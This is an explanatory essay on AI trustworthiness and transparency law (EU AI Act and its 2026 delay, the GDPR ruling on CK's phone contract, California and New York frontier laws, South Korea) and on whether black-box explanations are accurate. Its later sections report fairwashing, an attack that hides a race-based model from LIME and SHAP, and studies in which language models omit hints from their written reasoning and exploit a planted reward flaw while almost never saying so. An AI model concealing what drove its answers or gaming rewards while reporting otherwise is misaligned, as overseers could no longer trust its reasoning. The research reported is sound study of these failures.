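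Binding law eventually followed with the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act includes weaker versions of many of the prohibitions that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted. It bans some social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with certain AI systems. It does not cover military AI.

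This history refutes the claim that the guidelines prevented regulation, but it is harder to say whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Work on the guidelines therefore delayed the group's legal work by some months, but the reported cause was a tight schedule. Nobody can know whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without the guidelines.

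Metzinger's position was more mixed than his best-known phrase suggests. In April 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, published *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf" and repeated that calling a technology trustworthy is a conceptual mistake. But they praised the Commission for keeping its emphasis on trustworthiness, and thought its best proposal was to assess AI systems before they go on sale.

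In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) call "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", a term whose meaning people leave open so that groups with conflicting aims can unite behind it. Lawyers could read it as lawful AI, ethicists as ethical AI and engineers as robust AI. In their analysis, these groups did form a coalition, but industry's demands dominated it, and ethicists had to either approve what companies wanted or oppose them openly.

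### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) make a different criticism, of the AI Act itself, in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal treated "trustworthy" as meaning "of acceptable risk". The proposal banned uses whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable. It allowed other high-risk systems onto the market if they passed an assessment meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". To pass, a provider had to show, among other things, that any remaining risks were acceptable.

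Laux and colleagues first ask who decides what is acceptable. Under the proposal, the developers mostly decided. They want to sell the product, and many of them could assess their own systems without an outside auditor. People subject to a system's decisions had no defined role. Suppose the fraud model wrongly flags three in every hundred honest claimants. The company may consider that acceptable, while a wrongly flagged claimant who cannot pay her rent may not. They can agree on every fact about the model and still disagree, because acceptability is a value judgement.

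They also argue that certifying a system once, before it goes on sale, cannot establish trustworthiness, because an institution has to keep earning trust through repeated controls, communication and accountability. This criticism is only partly fair to the proposal, which required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it after sale. The final Act also gave affected people a right to complain to an authority. But it still requires remaining risks to be acceptable, and in most cases the provider is the first to judge whether they are.

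*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading, in which certification shows the public that someone competent has assessed a system. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, which European consumers know from toys and electrical goods, and regulators oversee the certification behind it. Someone who relies on a marked system therefore also relies on the people who certified it, which fits the philosophers' view that only people and institutions can be trustworthy. However, the mark is only as reliable as the assessment, and when a company assesses its own product, the public has to trust that company.

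### Replacing the word

One way to sort these objections is to replace "this system is trustworthy" with "this system meets these requirements" and see which objections still apply.

| Objection | After the replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have no goodwill or commitments (Ryan) | Disappears | A lift can meet a safety standard without goodwill |
| Trust means relying without checking (Loi) | Disappears | People have to check in order to know that a system complies |
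| The word lets organisations blame the machine (Bryson, Freiman) | Mostly disappears | Some person or company has to declare that the system complies, and can answer for a false declaration |
| Bad organisations can use good AI (Metzinger) | Survives | Requirements on a system do not stop misuse unless they also cover its users |
| Industry had too much influence (Klöver and Fanta) | Survives | Someone still has to choose the requirements |
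| Companies use ethics to delay law (Metzinger) | Survives for voluntary lists | A company can endorse a list that nobody enforces |
| Developers decide which risks are acceptable (Laux and colleagues) | Survives | Many requirements still depend on that judgement |

Some of the objections are mostly about language, and a government could meet them by editing its documents. The others concern who sets the requirements, who judges compliance and what happens to an organisation that fails. More specific wording would help a little with these, because a regulator can disprove a claim that a product meets a specific requirement much more easily than a claim that it is "trustworthy".

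Replacing the concept of trustworthiness with a list of requirements would also have a drawback. Laux and colleagues point out that the concept lets people ask whether the public's trust is justified, and a list of requirements does not answer that question on its own. They note that groups who have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that everyone else accepts. If the benefits agency once singled out a district for investigation without good cause, residents could have sound reasons to distrust its new model even if the model met every requirement.

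## What laws now require to be disclosed and explained

Legislators have made parts of the transparency principle legally binding, and the European Union has the most detailed rules. As of December 2026, companies there must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must explain important decisions that a computer makes alone. Most duties on systems that help officials, employers and banks make decisions about people do not start until December 2027.

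### The AI Act's timetable

Short of banning a system, the EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit or public benefits. The fraud model in the benefits example probably falls under Annex III. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act has separate transparency rules for chatbots and AI-made content, and for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models.

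The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who gets the information | Main exceptions | Highest fine | Start |
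|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13: instructions for high-risk systems | Provider | Deployer | Some items apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 50: chatbots and marking of AI-made content | Provider | Users of the chatbot; anyone with detection software | Obvious chatbots, standard editing, authorised crime-fighting | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older generators |
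| 50: deepfakes, published text, emotion recognition | Deployer | People who see, hear or are exposed to it | Text an editor has reviewed, authorised crime-fighting; lighter rule for art and satire | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |
| 53: general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Regulators on request, firms that build on the model, and the public (training summary only) | Most open-source models, except for the training summary | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
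| 86: explanation of a decision | Deployer | The person affected | Critical infrastructure, restrictions in other laws, cases that another EU right covers | Mostly left to member states | Unclear, probably not before 2 December 2027 |

Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and smaller ones the lower. The list of fines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* omits Article 13 but includes Article 16, which makes providers responsible for meeting Article 13's requirements.

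Article 86 is missing from that list, so each member state sets the penalty for deployers that refuse to give an explanation. The 2026 amendments created an exception for companies supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which can fine them for breaking any provision that applies to them. The Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. A technology company that screened job applicants with a system built on its own model could therefore face the full €15 million or 3% once Article 86 applies, while a bank that bought the same system would face the penalty set by its national law.

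### Notice: chatbots, marks and labels

The postponement hardly affected the Act's rules on chatbots and AI-made content. The European Commission's *Article 50*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, sets separate duties for those who build systems and those who use them.

Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first exchange. Providers don't have to do this if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

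The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* interpret the article for companies and regulators. According to a summary in the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, in which the AI communicates directly with a person. If the benefits agency put a chatbot on its website, the claimant would learn that she was typing to a machine. Article 50 would not entitle her to learn that a fraud model had scored her claim, because that model works in the background. Article 26 will fill this gap by requiring deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them, but this duty has been postponed.

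Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. According to the Commission's guidelines, source code, very short strings of text and output that only other machines will read need no mark. Tools that only help with standard editing are also exempt.

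Ordinary viewers cannot see a machine-readable mark, so anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also add a label that people can see or hear. A deepfake here means AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Context matters, so a computer-generated battle in a film is unlikely to count because the audience does not expect it to be real. The maker of an evidently artistic or satirical work must still disclose a deepfake but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

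The labelling duty does not cover people acting in a private capacity. Someone who posts a fake video of a politician for fun does not have to label it under the Act, but someone who regularly earns money from such videos does. Political fakes can spread widely without making anyone money, and viewers then depend on the provider's hidden mark and on a platform that checks for it.

The rule for written text is narrower. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked the facts and can stop publication. Text without a label may still have been written by AI, and the missing label suggests at most that a person is responsible for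 it.

Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must tell those people that the system is operating. According to the Commission's summary, Article 50 does not require them to state the system's purpose, although data protection law usually does.

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Only providers of content generators already on the market before that date had a grace period, which gave them until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The Commission had proposed a grace period lasting until February 2027, but the EU's legislators shortened it. Nobody has to label content made before 2 August 2026.

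### What signing the code of practice achieves

The Commission also promoted a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-made content. Under its first draft, published in December 2025, providers would combine techniques, such as information attached to a file and an invisible watermark in the content, because no single technique was reliable enough. The code covers marking, deepfakes and published text, but not chatbot notices or emotion recognition.

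The European Commission and the board of national regulators have assessed the code as adequate, and the Commission tells companies that signing it brings legal certainty. However, the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The amending regulation supports Orrick's reading, since it describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. A signatory could still be in breach if, for example, its watermark disappears whenever someone crops an image.

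Signing mostly makes dealings with regulators more predictable. Companies that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and may receive more requests for information. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

### Documentation: what builders must hand over

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail, and the measures that let people oversee it. The provider must also describe any changes it planned in advance, which is relevant because updates can make a caseworker's experience with a model out of date.

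The article requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This could be read as a ban on high-risk black boxes. On a more lenient reading, the company that sold the fraud model could meet the requirement by telling the agency that investigators had found errors in, say, 30 of every 100 past claims that scored above 80. A caseworker could then interpret a score of 87 without knowing what had produced it. The list of contents favours the lenient reading, because it includes the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". If every high-risk system had to be explainable, that qualifier would be unnecessary.

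The instructions must also describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups. If a company had tested the fraud model on single mothers and found that the model flagged them twice as often, it would have to tell the agency. The claimant would not see this, because only the deployer receives the instructions.

Providers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators, in a simplified form if they are small or medium-sized. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain it if they need it for their work. Under the 2026 amendments, they request it from the national market regulator, which must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could therefore find the problem with single mothers even if no claimant had complained.

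The European Commission's *Article 53* sets disclosure duties for providers of general-purpose models that vary by who receives the information. The provider must keep records of training, testing and evaluation and give them to regulators on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, though it can protect its trade secrets. For the public, it must publish only a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

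Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the first two sets of documents if they publish the model's numerical settings and information about its design and use. They must still publish the training summary, and the exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which mostly means the most powerful ones. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

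The Act's main tool for organisational disclosure is a public database, in which providers must register Annex III systems and public authorities must register their use of them. A provider can decide that a system used in an area listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such providers to register, but the legislators kept the requirement and deleted the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry. The public can still see which exemption a provider claims, but only regulators can ask for the assessment behind it.

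### A refused phone contract

The strongest right to an explanation now in force in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018. This right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The organisation responsible must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in an Austrian dispute over a cheap phone contract.

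A mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the case, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her, and Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 the court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

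That decision was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. CK sued again. The Vienna court noticed that the information the company had given her showed a very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

The court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna court then asked the EU's court whether the GDPR required all this.

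In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union began with the wording of the GDPR. The Dutch version calls for "useful" information, the Romanian for "relevant" information, and the English word "meaningful" can imply that a person can understand it. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered what the information is for. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The court concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

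Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Otherwise, a company could comply by sending a customer pages of algebra she could not use. Under the ruling, more disclosure does not always mean more transparency. The ruling also departs from the expert's approach, at least on what CK herself had to receive.

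The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler answer, in which the company told CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that her rating would have been good enough if she had been ten years older or had lived in another district. She could then argue that her age is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month, and ask whether the company was allowed to use it. The company also had to explain any difference between its result and the one it had first reported to her.

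The judges also said that a company must explain its system's decisions however complex the system is. This goes further than the EU guidelines of 2019, which recommended explanations "to the extent possible" and other safeguards for black boxes. The judges did not say what a company should do if it cannot work out how its model reached a result. Their suggestion implies that it could at least rerun the model with altered data, but they left open the technical question of whether the resulting account would be accurate. Breaches of the GDPR's rights of access can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the AI Act allows for any of the duties in the table.

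### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had decided for itself that its trade secrets prevented any further explanation. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal data about other people, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

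The judgment also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The GDPR requires someone to weigh the interests in each case, so a national law cannot settle the outcome in advance. The weighing may still favour the company on some points, but should not leave the person with no information.

This corrects a weakness in most principles documents, which leave that judgement to the organisation. But the remedy is slow. More than five years passed between the final Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling of February 2025, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long, though later applicants can rely on the result.

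### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which may exclude the benefits example because a caseworker suspended the payments. But in an earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA in 2023, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies on it heavily. The claimant may therefore be able to use the GDPR if the caseworker suspends nearly every claim that scores above 80, but probably not if the caseworker studies each file and often disagrees with the model.

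The AI Act provision in the European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person was involved. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

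The article does not expressly require a reason for the system's output. The agency might comply by writing that a high score had prompted a review, and that the caseworker had suspended payment because two claims shared a bank account. The claimant would still not know why the model had given her a high score. This limited wording is consistent with the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, which says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

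BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for fuller explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the article. On its view, a caseworker who relied almost entirely on the score would have to explain it, since it would be the main element of the decision. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, predicts that the article will have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its main value is therefore in decisions that people make with real help from AI, which may well be more common than fully automated ones.

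It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. It is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was in use before those rules start, the Act generally applies to the organisations that provide or use it only once its design changes significantly. The claimant would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and she may have to wait longer if the model was already in use.

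### Frontier developers in California and New York

American states have passed transparency laws with a different purpose. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

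These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, when they take precautions and how they protect a model from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with the model's intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and how much outsiders took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

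The law requires companies to set out their own approach to risk, follow it and make no misleading statements about it. It does not define an acceptable level of risk, so a careless company could comply by publishing a weak framework and keeping to it. But the state can now penalise a company for breaking a published commitment, which it could not do when such frameworks were voluntary. The penalty is small for these companies. Even for the smallest developer with the full duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

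New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is much like California's law after amendments that brought the two closer. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

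Neither law would help CK or the benefits claimant, because neither gives a person a right to learn why a system decided against her. Both require organisational disclosure, intended for the public, researchers and state officials. The EU takes a more confidential approach to the same risks. Developers that follow its 2025 code for general-purpose models send their safety frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risk.

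California also treats trade secrets differently from the EU's court. The developer makes the first decision about what to remove from its published documents, and no court weighs the public's interest before publication. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years.

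### Efforts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. Companies that support this argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that violated the constitutional right to free speech by forcing companies to disclose information. This directly threatens transparency laws, because courts sometimes treat a duty to publish as compelled speech. A law that requires factual reports about a product's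 risks is easier to defend than one that requires a company to express an opinion. SB 53 requires both to some extent, because assessing risk involves judgement.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court can strike one down, and Congress can override one with a federal law. The White House sent Congress proposals for such a law in March 2026, when both state laws remained on the books.

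### South Korea's framework act

South Korea has a single national law, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the AI industry with rules meant to build trust. Companies must tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes uses in health care, hiring and lending. They must also label generated content. Realistic fakes need a notice that people can clearly recognise, though the rule is lighter for artistic works.

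Companies that provide high-impact AI must also have a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria behind them and its training data, as far as technically feasible. Under the act's general principles, people whom AI significantly affects should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as technically and reasonably possible. A Korean lender with an opaque model can therefore use the model's complexity as a defence, which the EU's court refused to allow under the GDPR.

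The highest fine for failing to give notice is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government announced it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so as of December 2026 the law works mainly through guidance and official requests.

### Relief from a burden, or delay of the duties that matter most

People who talk to an AI system already have most of their protection under the EU's AI Act. Because of the EU's postponement, people whom an AI system helps to judge, such as job applicants and benefits claimants, have to wait for theirs, although they usually have more to lose.

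In the amending regulation, the European Union says it delayed the duties because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise providers. Enforcing the duties on time would have raised costs considerably, because companies would have had to design their own ways of complying and perhaps start again when the standards arrived. The European Union presents the changes as simplification that does not lower the level of protection.

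In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues companies needed more than extra time. In her view, the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, providers will face much the same burden in December 2027.

Many civil society groups objected for the opposite reason. In November 2025, 127 organisations, including trade unions, opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that late standards were a problem but were concerned about postponing the central rules. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

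The authorities' suggestion fits the evidence better than delaying everything. A provider may well need a standard to know how to measure accuracy or how robust a system has to be, but it can list a model's known weaknesses without one, and an agency can write "we used an AI system to select your claim for review". The disclosure duties do depend on knowing which systems are high-risk, and official guidance on that was also late, but there was little doubt about some systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The GDPR fills part of the gap because it already requires organisations to disclose and explain fully automated decisions, but it does much less for people whose cases an official decides with AI's help.

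The delay will also have effects after 2027. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the amending regulation that this exemption covers a whole product line, so a provider that sells one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical ones. The original Act had a similar exemption, but its cut-off for Annex III systems was August 2026. Moving it to December 2027 gives providers sixteen more months to bring systems to market under the exemption, and a reason to avoid significant design changes afterwards.

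Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the Act by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged. If the benefits agency keeps its present fraud model, the Act might not require it to tell claimants about the model and explain its role in their cases until then. A private employer that keeps using an unchanged system to sort job applications has no such deadline.

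## Whether explanations of black-box systems are accurate

A company that follows the principles documents, or the EU court's ruling on CK's phone contract, has to tell people why its system made a decision. The documents assume that the company can often give a useful explanation, even when the system is a black box. But explanations of black-box models usually come from a separate, post-hoc method, and critics say that such explanations may not describe what the model did. Rudin argues that they can never be completely accurate.

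An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Suppose the benefits agency tells the claimant that the model flagged her because her claim shares a bank account with another claim. She will probably find that plausible whether or not the shared account affected her score.

Defenders of post-hoc methods do not need to claim complete accuracy, because an explanation can leave out most of a calculation and still be right about which facts mattered. Rudin's argument therefore does not settle the dispute by itself. Much depends on how the methods work and how often they identify the right factors.

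### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Feature attribution methods give each input a number that is meant to show how much it contributed to an output. One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. For a refused loan applicant, it works as follows:

1. The software makes thousands of copies of her application and changes some of the entries in each at random.
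2. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real application.
4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, with one fixed weight for each input, and reports the largest weights.

The fitting step looks for the formula that minimises this sum over all the copies:

closeness to her application × (model's score − formula's score)²

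The applicant therefore receives a description of the formula, which approximates the model for people like her. Its accuracy depends on how similar those people must be. Suppose the model gives a low score to everyone who owes more than $20,000, and adds a little for each year at the same address. She owes $60,000. If the copies of her application list debts between $50,000 and $70,000, changing the debt never changes the score. The formula then gives debt a weight of about zero, and her short time at her address appears to be the main factor. If the copies list debts from nothing to $120,000, debt appears to be the main factor. Debt is the main reason for her low score in both cases, but she learns this only if a programmer chose the wider range.

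Random changes also produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The training data included no such applicants, so the model's scores for them reveal little about how it scores real ones.

### Shapley values: sharing out the score

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his solution to AI models in 2017, in a method called SHAP. It treats each fact about a person as a team member and the model's score as the earnings.

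The calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant, so the starting score is in practice an average over many other people. The software then reveals her facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. At each step, it fills in any hidden facts with values from other people's records and averages the resulting scores. It repeats this process for every possible order of the facts. A fact's Shapley value is the average change it caused across all the orders.

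Suppose a model uses only income and debt. For one applicant, the approval score is 0.50 with neither input, 0.60 with income only, 0.30 with debt only and 0.20 with both.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.30 |

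The two values add up to −0.30, which is the whole difference between 0.50 and her score of 0.20. Accounting for the whole difference is part of the method's appeal. But income gets 0 even though it moved the score in both orders. It raised the score when it was added first and lowered it when it was added after her debt, and the two effects cancelled out. A real model could easily behave like this. A good salary is usually a good sign, but past borrowers who earned well and still owed a lot may have defaulted more often than poorer people with the same debts.

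A refused applicant who read the explanation "income 0, debt −0.30" would conclude that her income did not affect the refusal. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.25. Applicants with the same debt but different incomes score 0.30 on average, enough for approval, so her income lowered her score below the threshold. If the bank had recorded her income wrongly, she would have good grounds for an appeal, but the explanation would have led her to overlook them.

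The applicant's Shapley values are calculated correctly, but they average each input's effect over different orders of adding the inputs, and she wants to know what would have happened if her income had been different. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have constructed models in which an input that cannot affect a decision gets a larger Shapley value than one that can. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, Shapley values and related methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. They proved only that this can happen, and the applicant cannot tell from her two values whether it has happened to her.

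### Counterfactual explanations: the change that would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form for automated decisions in 2017. If a bank's model refuses an application, for example, the software tries altered versions and looks for the one closest to the original that the model would approve. The bank can then write that the applicant would have qualified with $4,000 less debt.

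Anyone who can run the model can check that sentence by entering the lower debt and looking at the result. This is an advantage over LIME and Shapley values, whose numbers do not correspond to any single run of the model.

A true counterfactual can still mislead. Someone has to decide what "closest" means, for example whether $4,000 less debt is a bigger change than an extra year in a job, and this choice largely determines which change the applicant hears about. Suppose the model scores women lower, and an applicant would have qualified with $4,000 less debt or if she were a man. If the bank mentions only the debt, its explanation is true but conceals the discrimination.

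The statement also describes the model, not the world outside it. In *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) accept that the EU guidelines call for explanations people can use to contest a decision, but point out that neither feature attributions nor hypothetical changes to a model's inputs show what would happen if an organisation changed its policy. The benefits agency could rerun its fraud model without the bank-account field and see how the scores changed. But it would need evidence about how claimants behave, for example from a trial in some districts, to find out whether fraud would rise if the agency stopped checking for shared accounts.

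### When methods disagree

Post-hoc methods that are accurate and measure the same thing should give similar explanations of the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The study also compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs, and found that they often disagreed. Its measures included how many of the most important factors two methods had in common and whether both methods agreed that a factor raised or lowered the score. When people were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would use, most either relied on a favourite method or another rule of thumb, or did not know what to do.

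Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes near one case, while SHAP divides the difference between that case's score and an average score among the input features. But a letter to an applicant is unlikely to explain this, and an organisation that runs six methods can send the applicant whichever result is least embarrassing to itself.

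One response is to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare engineers some confusion but would not make the explanations more faithful, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper takes no position on how good such explanations are and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. That standard is reasonable for an engineer looking for bugs, who can discard a bad lead after an hour, but not for a claimant with only one appeal, who may have no second chance if the reason in her letter is wrong.

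### Explanations that hide a biased model

Besides picking a convenient method, a dishonest organisation can explain an unfair model with a fairer-looking one, a practice Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named "fairwashing" in 2019. They showed that a computer can search for a short list of rules that matches most of an unfair model's decisions while appearing to treat groups more equally than the model does.

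In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues tested an attack on LIME and SHAP. Using records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, they built a model that classified people by race alone. They then added a component that detected the artificial copies these methods create and classified those by a harmless factor, while real defendants were still classified by race. LIME correctly identified race as the main factor in the original model, but identified the harmless factor instead in the disguised one. The attack was less effective against SHAP, but it often worked there too.

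The researchers deliberately hid the model's bias, and there is no reason to think that most companies do this. The experiment still matters for honest companies, because it shows how little these methods' explanations depend on how the model treats real people. A regulator that accepted LIME's output as proof of fairness would have approved the model, although an auditor would have found the bias quickly by comparing the results for Black and white defendants.

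### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a better explanation than LIME's, because the model produces it while working toward the answer, and on hard problems the written steps help the model get the answer right. An agency could have a language model assess a claim and put the reasoning in the file.

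Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model's explanation of its answer could leave out what had influenced the answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

The 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested newer models by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was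 usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader could not have spotted the omission by a lack of detail.

Training models to get correct answers on harder tasks made their reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, models learned to exploit a planted flaw that earned them marks for wrong answers. They exploited it more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

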